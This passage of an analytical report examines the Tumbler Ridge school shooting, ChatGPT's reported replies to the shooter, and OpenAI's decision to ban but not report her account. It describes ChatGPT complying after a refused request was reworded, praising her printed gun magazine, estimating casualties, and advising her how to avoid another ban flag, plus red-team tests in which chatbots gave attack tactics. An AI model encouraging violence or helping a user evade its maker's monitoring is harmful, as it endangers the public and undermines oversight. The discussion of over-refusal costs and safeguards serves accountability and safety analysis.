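Historical questions are hard to judge because the facts are public and many people have good reasons to want them. These rules would probably have allowed the shooter's last exchanges, which were about past shootings, if the model had no other context. A hypothetical question can be riskier than a historical one, because an answer about what would happen in an imagined attack may contain the same information as advice about a real one.

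OpenAI's rules may have permitted ChatGPT to engage with the scenario of a firearm in a classroom after the shooter reworded it, but its reported reply seems hard to reconcile with them. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants a neutral, factual answer without "calculations, or strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". OpenAI could argue that a casualty estimate is not an instruction, but the passage Follman quotes is admiring and includes a calculation.

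A breach of the Model Spec would not be surprising, because OpenAI states in the document that the models in public use "do not yet fully reflect" it. Outsiders had little evidence of how large the gap was. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper proposing an automated way to check models against their makers' published rules, noted that nobody had yet done a systematic audit.

### Long conversations, agreeable answers and separate systems

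At least three known weaknesses could have contributed to the replies. Patterns across many messages are difficult to recognise, chatbots tend to agree with their users, and the model that answers is separate from the system that monitors accounts. The public evidence is strongest for the third.

A request that looks harmless alone can be alarming when read with the messages around it. Mother Jones gives an example from the case of a man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Less than three minutes before the shooting began, ChatGPT answered his question about how to operate his weapon. Any new gun owner might have asked the same thing, but his chat logs also showed months of loneliness and suicidal thoughts. A person who had read the whole history would have judged the question very differently.

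ChatGPT can take earlier messages in a conversation into account, but OpenAI says that when a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the service shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material. The model's own replies are also part of the text it is continuing, so a conversation that has been violent for a long time can make another violent reply more likely. OpenAI tries to prevent this by instructing the model not to let its previous messages change how it interprets the higher-level principles in OpenAI's rules. Training can make a model follow that instruction more often, but still not reliably.

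The shooter exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, so this weakness could easily have played a part. That is conjecture, because nobody outside the case knows whether those messages came in a few very long conversations or hundreds of short ones. The weakness also isn't needed to explain why ChatGPT reversed the refusal that Follman describes in most detail. ChatGPT complied after a slight change of wording, which can happen in a conversation of only two or three messages.

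Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. It arises partly from training on human ratings, because people tend to like replies that flatter or support them. *SpecEval* notes that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, was excessively sycophantic. OpenAI banned the first account about two months later.

The tone of several quoted replies fits this weakness. ChatGPT called the shooter's printed magazine "super cute" and assured her that she could "still be twisted". OpenAI's rules forbid a model to encourage illicit behaviour as well as to assist with it, so such praise could break them even if it contained no useful information. But a sycophantic tone doesn't prove that sycophancy made ChatGPT answer requests it had refused. It might have complied because the new wording looked more innocent, and its friendly tone might just be how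 it usually replies. Researchers could test this by giving the same model both wordings of the request many times, if they knew which model it was and still had access to it.

OpenAI separates answering from monitoring by design. Its October 2025 rules leave much of the response to misuse to other parts of the company's system, such as monitoring for unusual activity and action against accounts. In a passage on requests to translate or rework a user's own text, OpenAI explains that the model will often not have enough context to judge. That is reasonable, since a monitoring system can examine an account over weeks. But doubtful cases can get past both if OpenAI relies on each to catch what the other lets through.

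This is close to what happened in Tumbler Ridge. The ban closed the first account but didn't change how the model would respond to the same person on another one. When the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, it advised her on how to avoid another flag, and nothing in the coverage suggests that her admission reached the people or software responsible for enforcing the ban. OpenAI said it missed the second account until after the attack, which makes the gap between the chats and enforcement fairly clear, though the exact cause remains unclear.

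### Tests of ChatGPT and other chatbots

Follman's test shows how uneven the refusals could be. On 14 April 2026, nine weeks after the attack, he opened a free ChatGPT account and posed in voice mode as a person preparing for a mass shooting. He began with ordinary questions about guns. When he hinted at something more sinister, the chatbot started to stress legal and safe shooting, and it continued to do so as he persisted.

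Follman then set up another account, which took about a minute, and asked similar questions. This time ChatGPT gave him extensive advice on weapons and tactics over about 20 minutes, along with a good deal of encouragement. It continued after he mentioned past school shootings and the possibility that police would fire at him. Eventually it declined a question, answered a reworded version, and then became consistently more cautious. Follman never stated that he planned to kill anyone, but he writes that he came "awfully close".

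Follman raised the same subject from both accounts on the same day, but one conversation ended in steady refusals while the other produced a long series of tactical answers. This difference is the most useful result, though Follman couldn't explain it. The cause may have been chance, the order of his questions or some difference between the accounts. The test shows that ChatGPT could fail on this scale, but two conversations are too few to measure how often it does.

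Follman showed the results to a threat-assessment expert with decades of experience, who spoke anonymously. The expert considered the method valid and the results "very disturbing". His main criticism was that the replies did almost nothing to encourage doubt in a person who might still have some. He said young attackers are often ambivalent, and someone in that state needs to be asked what is wrong and advised to tell an adult. OpenAI's own rules are closer to the expert's view than ChatGPT's behaviour was. Under the October 2025 version of those rules, the better reply to a user who writes of wanting to shoot someone suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support, and a bare refusal is slightly deficient.

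OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions about the test, including whether its systems had flagged his account. A spokesperson told him that the company had a "zero-tolerance policy" on the use of its tools to assist violence and had "already strengthened" its safeguards. The spokesperson did not say whether it had done so before or after 14 April. Mother Jones disclosed in the article that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit gives the magazine an interest in OpenAI's reputation, though Follman published long extracts from the conversation, which OpenAI could have challenged.

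The largest independent comparison is *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, which worked with the broadcaster CNN. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces the report's summary. They ran the tests in November and December, when the shooter's second account may well have been active. According to LexisNexis' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!': Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. Their scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues.

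Researchers tested ten chatbots, and eight of them assisted the supposed attackers in more than half of their replies. Desmarais (2026) instead counts nine chatbots, eight of them willing to help, and more than 700 replies. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in every case and Meta AI in 97%. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. According to DIGIT, Claude refused in 68% of cases and actively discouraged violence in 76%. It therefore discouraged the user without refusing in at least 8% of cases.

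ChatGPT was among the eight, and DIGIT reports that it gave "actionable information" about locations and weapons in a majority of its replies. The testers had signalled an interest in violence. OpenAI's rules require refusal once a user indicates an illicit purpose, so it is hard to excuse those replies by pointing to the rules' leniency on ambiguous requests. The test suggests that ChatGPT often failed to follow those rules around the time the shooter was using it.

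The exact percentages are less reliable. Seven hundred replies spread over nine or ten chatbots is about 70 to 80 each. The difference between Perplexity and Meta AI would therefore be only two or three replies. Even if the replies were to a random sample of violent requests, Claude's 68% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The results also depend on what the researchers counted as assistance, since information about a location can mean a public address or advice on choosing a target. Gizmodo described the findings as apparently limited in "scope and statistical rigor" but still striking.

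Several of the companies said they had made safety changes since the tests. Follman's April conversation suggests that any changes OpenAI had made by then were incomplete, at least in voice mode, which may not use the same model as typed chat. Neither test covers the models OpenAI has released since the spring, so the results can't show how ChatGPT would respond now.

### The October 2026 revision

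OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026, five days before The Tyee ran the Follman article. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

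OpenAI's approach to violent requests has probably changed little. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the new text with an earlier version and found the "red line" principles unchanged, including the commitment that nobody should use OpenAI's models to facilitate acts of violence. He judged the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". He criticised OpenAI for putting less emphasis on preventing physical harm when explaining the purpose of its highest-level rules, but thought most of the important elements were still there.

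The most relevant addition is a section on context, which explains how a model should use earlier conversations, saved memories and other evidence to understand what a person wants. In principle, this could help with a user like the shooter, whose requests looked worse together than separately. But a history of months of violent stories might make a model more cautious about a question on weapons, or it might lead the model to treat the question as a request for more dark fiction. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as telling the model to adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it, which leaves open how the model should respond in such a case.

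He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, that is a serious shortcoming here, because a user who mixes fantasy with real preparation is one of the most difficult cases. Better use of memory would also do little about a banned user who opens a new account, since that account begins with no history. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the document describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI still warns that its live models don't fully match it.

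### What stricter refusal would cost

OpenAI could train ChatGPT to refuse far more requests about violence, but most people who make them are harmless. In a hypothetical year, a million people ask a chatbot for a violent scene and ten of them are planning an attack. Stricter training that stopped all ten but also refused 5% of the others would turn away about 50,000 harmless people, or 5,000 for each would-be attacker. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, the harmless people refused would still far outnumber the attackers stopped.

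Refusing a request may not prevent a shooting, because the person may find the information elsewhere or need no information at all. Many people would still gladly accept 50,000 frustrated novelists if that prevented even one school shooting, but some of those refused would have more at stake than a novel. A parent may want to know whether an unfamiliar printed object in a teenager's bedroom is part of a gun. A teacher may want to ask whether a pupil's violent essay is a warning sign, and a researcher may need to study how past attackers prepared. Refusing these people could make an attack slightly harder to prevent.

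OpenAI has consistently put a high value on avoiding needless refusals. When it revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it presented "intellectual freedom" as the ability to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. Needless refusals also annoy customers, which gives the company a commercial reason to avoid them.

The CCDH test can't show how well any company balances refusing dangerous requests against answering harmless ones, because its published results cover only users who seemed dangerous. Claude refused more often than ChatGPT, perhaps because it was better at recognising danger, or perhaps only because it refused more requests of every kind. A fair comparison would give each chatbot the same number of harmless requests on the same subjects and count the refusals.

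How much refusals inconvenience writers also depends on what the model refuses. Unlike a ban on violent fiction, a firm refusal to estimate casualties would hardly affect them, since a novelist can make up the number. Refusing advice on how to avoid OpenAI's monitoring would also affect them little if OpenAI let them appeal to a human reviewer instead. The replies that have attracted the most criticism in this case are therefore among those OpenAI could prevent with the least inconvenience to writers, provided that it can train a model to recognise them reliably.

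## Why did OpenAI ban the account without telling the police, and would it act differently now?

OpenAI did not call the police in June 2025 because its leaders decided the shooter's conversations broke its rules but showed no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Some employees disagreed and wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. OpenAI now says it would refer the same account to the police, and a steep rise in its referrals makes that plausible. There is much less reason to think it would catch the shooter's second account.

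### From the flag to the ban

Over several days in June 2025, the shooter described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees debated it. Some saw her messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders declined, and OpenAI banned the account.

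O'Leary (2026) explained in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February that human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. A reviewer can usually answer the first question from the text alone, but the second requires a prediction about a person. OpenAI's staff probably had little to go on except what she had typed, and probably knew nothing about her household. Mother Jones reports that she had been hospitalised involuntarily and that police went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. The RCMP knew the household but had not seen the conversations.

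Some of the missing information was on social media. The Wall Street Journal found archived posts in which the shooter showed herself at a gun range and claimed to have made a bullet cartridge with a 3D printer. The Journal does not date these posts, and the coverage does not report whether OpenAI's reviewers look at anything outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI has described its June 2025 threshold for referring an account to police in two ways. O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The first is narrower, since a person can be dangerous without typing out a plan. OpenAI has not published the internal wording its staff applied.

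Both versions of the rule require the danger to be imminent. The shooter attacked eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, in the ordinary sense of the word. In that case the rule itself was at fault, because someone moving slowly towards an attack might not meet it until the final days, when a warning is least useful.

OpenAI also told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Those concerns are real. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that the police have often mishandled the reports they received. A threat-assessment leader in U.S. law enforcement described the opposite mistake to the magazine, saying that organisations notice something worrying,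 think about the consequences of a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it".

That official's last point applies closely to OpenAI. Once staff have discussed a threat and recorded their concern, the organisation is in a worse position if the person later kills someone. A source in Canadian law enforcement told the magazine that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by cutting ties with the user. The source offered no inside knowledge of the decision, so this is an opinion about motive. But a ban without a referral does cut ties with a user who worried staff, so the company loses sight of that person and nobody else is alerted.

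### Who decided?

In 30 lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026, survivors and witnesses allege that OpenAI's professional investigators wanted to call the RCMP and that executives responsible for the company's image stopped them. Bond reports both the allegation and the company's denial, made by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer.

| | The plaintiffs | OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
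| **Did staff want to call the police?** | The Intelligence and Investigations team recommended alerting the RCMP | The company considered a referral | Some of about a dozen employees urged it |
| **Who decided against it?** | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, with Sam Altman's approval | Lehane was not involved; it has not said who was | "Leaders", whom it does not name |
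| **Why?** | To protect the company's public image | The activity did not meet the threshold | Gives only OpenAI's explanation |

The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove from their own knowledge. They also did not name him as a defendant. Kwon said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him "in any way". He also denied that political or public relations factors played a role. Internal records could easily disprove a false statement about who reports to whom, so Kwon would have taken a considerable risk by inventing one during a lawsuit.

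Kwon is not a neutral witness, though. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, so if the decision did not come from Lehane's side of the company, it may well have come from his. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon also does not name the person who decided, deny that investigators recommended calling the police, or address the claim that Altman approved the outcome.

The Journal's reporting supports part of the plaintiffs' case. It came six months before the September lawsuits, relied on people familiar with the matter, and establishes fairly well that employees pressed for a call to the police and that leaders refused. But the Journal reported that "some" employees urged a call, which is a weaker claim than a recommendation from the whole team. No published source gives the number of employees, out of the dozen, who wanted to call the police, so the leaders may have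 sided with the majority of their staff or overruled almost all of them.

The plaintiffs and OpenAI may also disagree less than they appear to about what the investigators found. According to the complaints, the team decided that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be imminent as well as credible, so the investigators could have reached this finding and the leaders could still have concluded that the case fell short.

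The families who sued in April alleged that OpenAI kept quiet to protect its reputation and its upcoming stock-market listing, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). It isn't obvious how a single confidential call to the RCMP would have threatened either. The theory makes more sense if executives feared setting a precedent, because reporting this user would have meant reporting others like her, and the public would eventually have learned how closely OpenAI reads some conversations. The coverage contains no document or witness account showing that anyone reasoned this way.

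A separate Journal report suggests a more ordinary explanation. According to Inshorts' summary, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, employees at a meeting pushed to alert the authorities more often than the 15 to 30 cases a year that OpenAI typically referred, while the company's legal team argued for users' privacy. The summary does not date the meeting or connect it with the shooter's account, but if the same disagreement shaped the June decision, the lawyers' caution would be enough to explain it. They may also have been concerned about legal risk, since a company that wrongly reports a customer to the police can expect to be sued.

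Messages and meeting notes from June 2025 would probably show who decided and why. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them. He was describing a general problem in the industry, and nothing in the article suggests he saw this decision being made.

### The day after the attack

OpenAI met British Columbia officials on 11 February and did not mention the banned account. The two sides had scheduled the meeting before the attack, according to meadowlakeNOW's *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 12 February, the company asked the province for RCMP contact information, which is consistent with the CBC's finding, cited by Mother Jones, that OpenAI began contacting the RCMP two days after the attack.

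The request suggests that OpenAI's staff had no established contact at the RCMP, the police force responsible for Tumbler Ridge, and that the company had done little to prepare for making a referral in Canada. The lack of a contact does not explain why OpenAI didn't tell the police in June 2025, since anyone can telephone the RCMP.

Ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February, four days after the Journal's story. CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* reports that Solomon complained afterwards that the company's representatives had brought no "substantial new safety measures", though they promised to return with proposals. Fortune (2026) reports that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, told OpenAI's head of policy and six colleagues that he expected changes, and that the government would step in if the company did not make them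 "very quickly". O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

### Altman's apology

During a conference call in March with Premier David Eby and Tumbler Ridge mayor Darryl Krakowka, Altman agreed to apologise. Eby called the conversation "tough". He said Altman had also agreed to help develop recommendations on mandatory reporting, CJDC TV reported.

Altman apologized in late April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account OpenAI had banned in June. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Turki.

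In the passages that Turki quotes, Altman apologises only for the failure to report the first account. He does not say that staff misapplied the threshold or that the threshold was wrong, and he doesn't mention the second account or anything ChatGPT wrote. The public knew almost nothing about ChatGPT's replies in April, but OpenAI had found the second account in February and shared it with the police. When Altman apologised in April, OpenAI could therefore already have known about the replies that caused so much anger in September.

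Four days after the apology, OpenAI described its review process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Harrison Dupré objected in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's post did not mention Tumbler Ridge or any other attack linked to ChatGPT. She noted that it appeared while reporters were asking for comment on the seven families' lawsuits, which became public the next day. The timing suggests that the lawsuits prompted OpenAI's post, but it is still one of the fullest public descriptions of how the company decides whether to call the police.

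### Would OpenAI refer the first account today?

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". She said this was mainly because the company had loosened its criteria. Reviewers can now treat a case as serious even if the user has not discussed the "target, means, and timing" of an attack.

The looser criteria could have changed the outcome for the first account. According to Follman, the shooter asked about mass killing at a real shopping mall, which at least resembles a target, and OpenAI's software flagged her for gun violence. The coverage includes no date for an attack. A reviewer who needed every part of a plan would have found the date missing, but the looser criteria could have allowed a referral to police without it.

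Yet OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" in the policy it published in April, where it promises to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If a case can qualify without any sign of timing, reviewers must be using "imminent" loosely, perhaps to mean that violence could happen at any time. The company says reviewers assess the most serious cases with "structured criteria", but it has not published them, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the June 2025 account would qualify.

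Hindsight is another reason for caution, because O'Leary gave this assurance 16 days after the attack, when everyone at OpenAI knew what the user had gone on to do. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with similar ones from users who never hurt anybody, and ask trained reviewers who didn't know the outcomes which accounts they would refer. OpenAI could run this test and publish the results without identifying any users.

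OpenAI probably loosened its referral criteria between August 2025 and February 2026, quite possibly before the attack. In a policy summary published that August and quoted by Mother Jones, the company still said that reviewers might refer cases involving an "imminent threat of serious physical harm". O'Leary later wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago".

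If so, OpenAI already had a standard before 10 February under which it says it would have reported the shooter. It did not apply that standard to her because it had closed her case in June. O'Leary's letter does not commit the company to reviewing earlier bans for violence under the new criteria. Such a review would take staff time and send the police some old and mistaken leads. But a person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that flagged accounts are a tiny fraction of the chatbot's use, and the accounts that staff have debated referring must be fewer still.

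### The other commitments

The letter also says that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. They could improve reviewers' judgement, particularly when a user mixes violent fantasy with suicidal thoughts. But in June 2025, some of OpenAI's own employees had already recognised the danger, and their leaders decided not to call the police. Expert advisers might not have changed that decision if leaders could overrule them. Mother Jones asked OpenAI about the experts it consults and how it assesses cases, but received no answer.

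O'Leary promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police. Turki reports that by late April OpenAI said it had created such a channel. This is the easiest of the commitments to carry out and would save time in an emergency, but it would not have helped in June 2025, because OpenAI had decided not to contact the police.

She also promised that ChatGPT would do more to calm users in distress and direct them to local help. Such responses might have reached the shooter on either account without any decision by OpenAI's staff. In Follman's voice-mode test on 14 April, ChatGPT's replies did little to make a would-be attacker reconsider, which suggests that OpenAI still had work to do.

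Reporting on the province's lawsuit in September, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) says that the promised reforms "were never delivered". That is too sweeping, given the police channel and the increase in referrals. Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) also notes that no court has tested the lawsuit's claims. But the accusation is hard to answer because OpenAI mostly promised to "continue" or "strengthen" things, without giving others a way to measure whether it had.

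### How many cases does OpenAI refer?

OpenAI published its first known count of referrals to law enforcement on 30 October 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 between July and September. At that rate it would make about 800 a year, between 27 and 53 times the 15 to 30 a year that the Journal reported.

The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same thing. The lower one comes from a short summary that doesn't specify which years it covers. User growth and new software that flags more conversations could each explain some of the increase, but a difference this large is hard to explain unless OpenAI has become much more willing to call the police. The increase is the best evidence that the company's practice has changed since June 2025.

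Referrals are still extremely rare. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones. That is about 230 billion over three months, or roughly one referral for every billion queries. This rate does not show whether 200 referrals is too many or too few.

Judging that requires knowing what happened after the referrals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. If the police found a real danger in 150 of the 200 cases, OpenAI may still be reporting too few people. If they found a real danger in only 5, OpenAI has sent officers to 195 people who posed no threat, and German's warning about false alarms looks well founded.

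OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities alleged that for two months the farmer had talked about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man's lawyer says he is innocent.

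The Brazilian case shows that OpenAI can warn police in another country through the FBI, a route it could presumably have tried for Canada in 2025. The case is weaker evidence for the quarterly figure, because the referral came before the quarter began and so cannot be one of the 200. Rijo reports that the authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August, which puts his arrest at about 20 June.

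His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators what the man had typed but not ChatGPT's replies. If the company had done the same with the shooter's first account, the RCMP would have learned what she was asking but not whether the chatbot was encouraging her, and officers would have wanted to know both to judge how serious she was.

OpenAI regularly publishes two other sets of figures that readers could mistake for referrals. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, compared with ten in the previous six months. Governments made those requests, so they don't measure how often OpenAI comes forward on its own. The page also lists 126,597 reports that OpenAI itself made to a U.S. clearing house for child sexual exploitation, so the company can count and publish its own reports about another kind of harm.

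O'Leary had promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". OpenAI now plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, so it will leave out the June 2025 decision, the months when the shooter used her second account, and the period just after the attack. Rijo adds that the company has not committed to including referral counts by country.

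### What would have caught the second account?

OpenAI already had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, and O'Leary wrote that it covers those banned for violent activity. She did not explain why it missed the shooter's second account. One clue in her letter is that the company discovered the account after the shooter's name became public. Global News describes the account as "linked to her name".

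This suggests that something in the account, perhaps the name itself or an email address, identified her to anyone who knew what to look for. If the first account contained the same detail, software could have matched the two accounts months earlier. Otherwise, OpenAI would have needed something else to link them, such as a shared device, phone number or payment card. The company has not said what its system compares. It has a fair reason, since a full description would help other banned users avoid detection, but it could disclose the details to a regulator or an independent auditor in confidence.

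A banned user's new account may also be too ordinary to attract suspicion. Harrison Dupré writes that OpenAI's customer service "has been found encouraging" people to open a new account after the company deactivated their old one. There is no evidence that customer service gave the shooter this advice. But if many people return at the company's encouragement, software cannot treat every return as a warning sign. It has to take into account why OpenAI closed the earlier account, and someone banned for planning violence should get far more scrutiny than someone banned for sending spam.

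O'Leary promised to improve detection and to concentrate on the "highest risk offenders", which is the right priority. OpenAI has published no results, such as how many returning users it has caught. Even with a much better system, a determined person could borrow a relative's details or move to another company's chatbot. One threat-assessment source with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people under scrutiny often "work around an account ban and keep going".

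OpenAI could also have caught the second account from its contents, without knowing who owned it. O'Leary committed the company to reassessing "periodically" how readily its software flags violent conversations. More sensitive software would help only if the old software missed the account, and OpenAI has not said whether it did. If the software flagged the account and nobody acted, the company needed more reviewers or better decisions, and more flags could have made the backlog worse.

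The changes OpenAI announced on 30 October are more relevant to this account than most of the February commitments. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixated on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. This could have affected its help with the magazine, because the shooter was writing about mass shootings in the same period.

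None of these safeguards depends on recognising a returning user. But ending a chat does not warn anyone outside the company, and the coverage does not report whether OpenAI will send the conversations it ends to human reviewers. Without human review, a paused user could start again on a third account. Bot Mutiny also notes that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or given a date for any single safeguard. The company said only that the safeguards would start to roll out within weeks.

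OpenAI also plans to withhold practical information about weapons from users it believes are under 18, even if they show no violent intent. Judge Corley wrote that the shooter had identified herself as a minor, so the new rule might have blocked the advice on the magazine if OpenAI's software had treated her as one. But she had turned 18 by the time of the attack, which would have ended the protection unless the software still treated her as a minor.

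Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. An alert in June 2025 might have reached the shooter's mother, who could have told the police or made sure there were no guns within reach. But OpenAI did not let parents link accounts until that autumn, and the alerts only work in families that choose to link them.

Referring the first account to the police would have been more reliable than any of these measures, because it did not depend on OpenAI finding her second account. The RCMP would have had a reason to look again at a young woman it already knew, and could have asked OpenAI whether she had other accounts. OpenAI could also have given the same warning a few months later by reviewing old bans under the looser criteria. In either case, the police might not have acted in time, and seizing the household's guns again might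 not have stopped her. Mother Jones reports that the guns the police had earlier taken and returned were not the ones she used.

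## Did the chatbot's advice contribute to the attack?

ChatGPT's replies may have contributed to the attack, but no public evidence shows that the shooter would have acted differently without them. Critics of OpenAI often combine three claims: that ChatGPT gave her knowledge she used, that it strengthened her intention to kill, and that it took the place of people who might have stopped her. The claim about knowledge has the most support, because Follman reports that ChatGPT helped her with a real weapon part. The claim about intention is plausible but very hard to prove. The claim about replacing people became harder to defend in October, when U.S. prosecutors alleged that she had discussed the attack with another person for months.

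ChatGPT contributed to the attack if, without its replies, the attack would have been less likely, later or less deadly. It could have done so without being the only cause. Judging whether it did means considering the many other things that were pushing the shooter towards violence.

### Other influences on the shooter

She dropped out of school at 14, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mother Jones reports a history of suicidal thoughts, drug abuse and heavy engagement with violent and extremist material online, as well as the 2023 fire and the involuntary hospital stay.

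*New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes an FBI complaint against James Bryant, an American accused of conspiring with her. The complaint, sworn by FBI agent Joseph Rico, alleges that she became angrier and more suicidal after going into hospital, and often spoke of plans to shoot relatives and other people. She may therefore have been talking about killing well before June 2025, the date of the earliest violent ChatGPT conversations that anyone has described.

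She also had guns and knew how to use them. She had posted videos of herself shooting and had held a minor's firearms licence until 2024. The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reports that Bryant told officers the shooter had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hidden them in her room.

According to that headline, one of the guns was a rifle that the RCMP had once confiscated, but the authorities said in February that she had not used the guns they seized and returned. In November, Global News reported on a court filing that also claims the RCMP gave back a gun she later used. If the newer account is right, keeping that gun might have done more to prevent or limit the attack than any change in ChatGPT's replies, though she may have had other guns.

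She pursued her interest in violence outside ChatGPT too. About five months before the attack, she joined a forum devoted to footage of real deaths, which had attracted several other mass shooters. She also used Roblox, a platform where users build their own games, to make one that simulated a mall shooting. Mother Jones points out that no scientific evidence shows gender identity to be a causal factor in mass shootings, though some commentators blamed the attack on her being transgender.

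### The alleged accomplice

A grand jury indicted Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, for conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country (Owen, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect James Bryant pleads not guilty in U.S. court*). Bryant, who goes by Melody and uses female pronouns, pleaded not guilty in October. Her trial is due to begin on 21 December, and prosecutors have yet to prove any of the allegations. She remains in custody after a judge denied her bail (Steacy, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect denied bail by U.S. judge*).

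Prosecutors allege that Bryant and the shooter met through a video-chat service in 2023 and discussed the attack in private Discord messages from November 2025 until the day it happened. *Arrest in Tumbler Ridge shooting raises questions about Discord's role in massacre* (Ghobrial, 2026) reports that the platform's role has since come under scrutiny. Owen reports that Bryant allegedly advised the shooter on where to carry out the attack, sent her money for a lighter to use with an explosive device, and helped set up an attempted livestream. The shooter did not know how to drive, and after the killings at the house Bryant allegedly explained how to start the family's car.

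If this is true, another person gave her practical help when she needed it. None of the published ChatGPT exchanges is as clearly connected to what she did next.

The allegations also make it harder to dismiss the June 2025 conversations on her first ChatGPT account as fiction. According to the complaint, she asked Bryant on 6 January 2026 whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall. Follman says the first account contained requests about mass killing at a real mall, and her Roblox game was also set in a mall. A mall attack therefore seems to have been a serious possibility for her, perhaps for months. The published ChatGPT exchanges do not cover her switch from a mall to the school, but prosecutors say she discussed it with Bryant.

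Some of the complaint relies on what Bryant told officers, and she has an obvious interest in how they see her role. The messages and the payment record should be more reliable.

### How threat assessors understand an attack

Threat assessors usually describe a path to violence that often starts with a grievance, such as a belief that a school or a relative has wronged the person. The person comes to see violence as an answer, looks into how to carry it out, and then prepares by getting weapons or practising. Many people stop, turn back or spend years fantasising without going further. Researchers worked out this path largely by studying people who did attack, so it is more useful for knowing what to look for than for predicting who will act.

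On this view, ChatGPT could have moved the shooter toward the attack or held her back at several points. The published exchanges involve fantasy, research and preparation. According to the FBI complaint, she felt mistreated and blamed her old school for damaging her education and a relative's. Nothing in the coverage suggests that ChatGPT gave her this grievance.

Many attackers reveal their intentions to other people beforehand, sometimes without meaning to. Threat assessors call this leakage and value it because it gives somebody a chance to intervene. Mother Jones reports that the shooter signalled on social media a desire to harm herself and others. If the prosecutors are right, she also told Bryant outright.

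Her conversations with ChatGPT were an unusual kind of leakage because normally only the AI company can see what a user types to a chatbot, whereas a classmate who sees a threatening post can tell a teacher. In June 2025, the people who could act on her messages were OpenAI's employees, who had never met her.

### Did ChatGPT give her knowledge she used?

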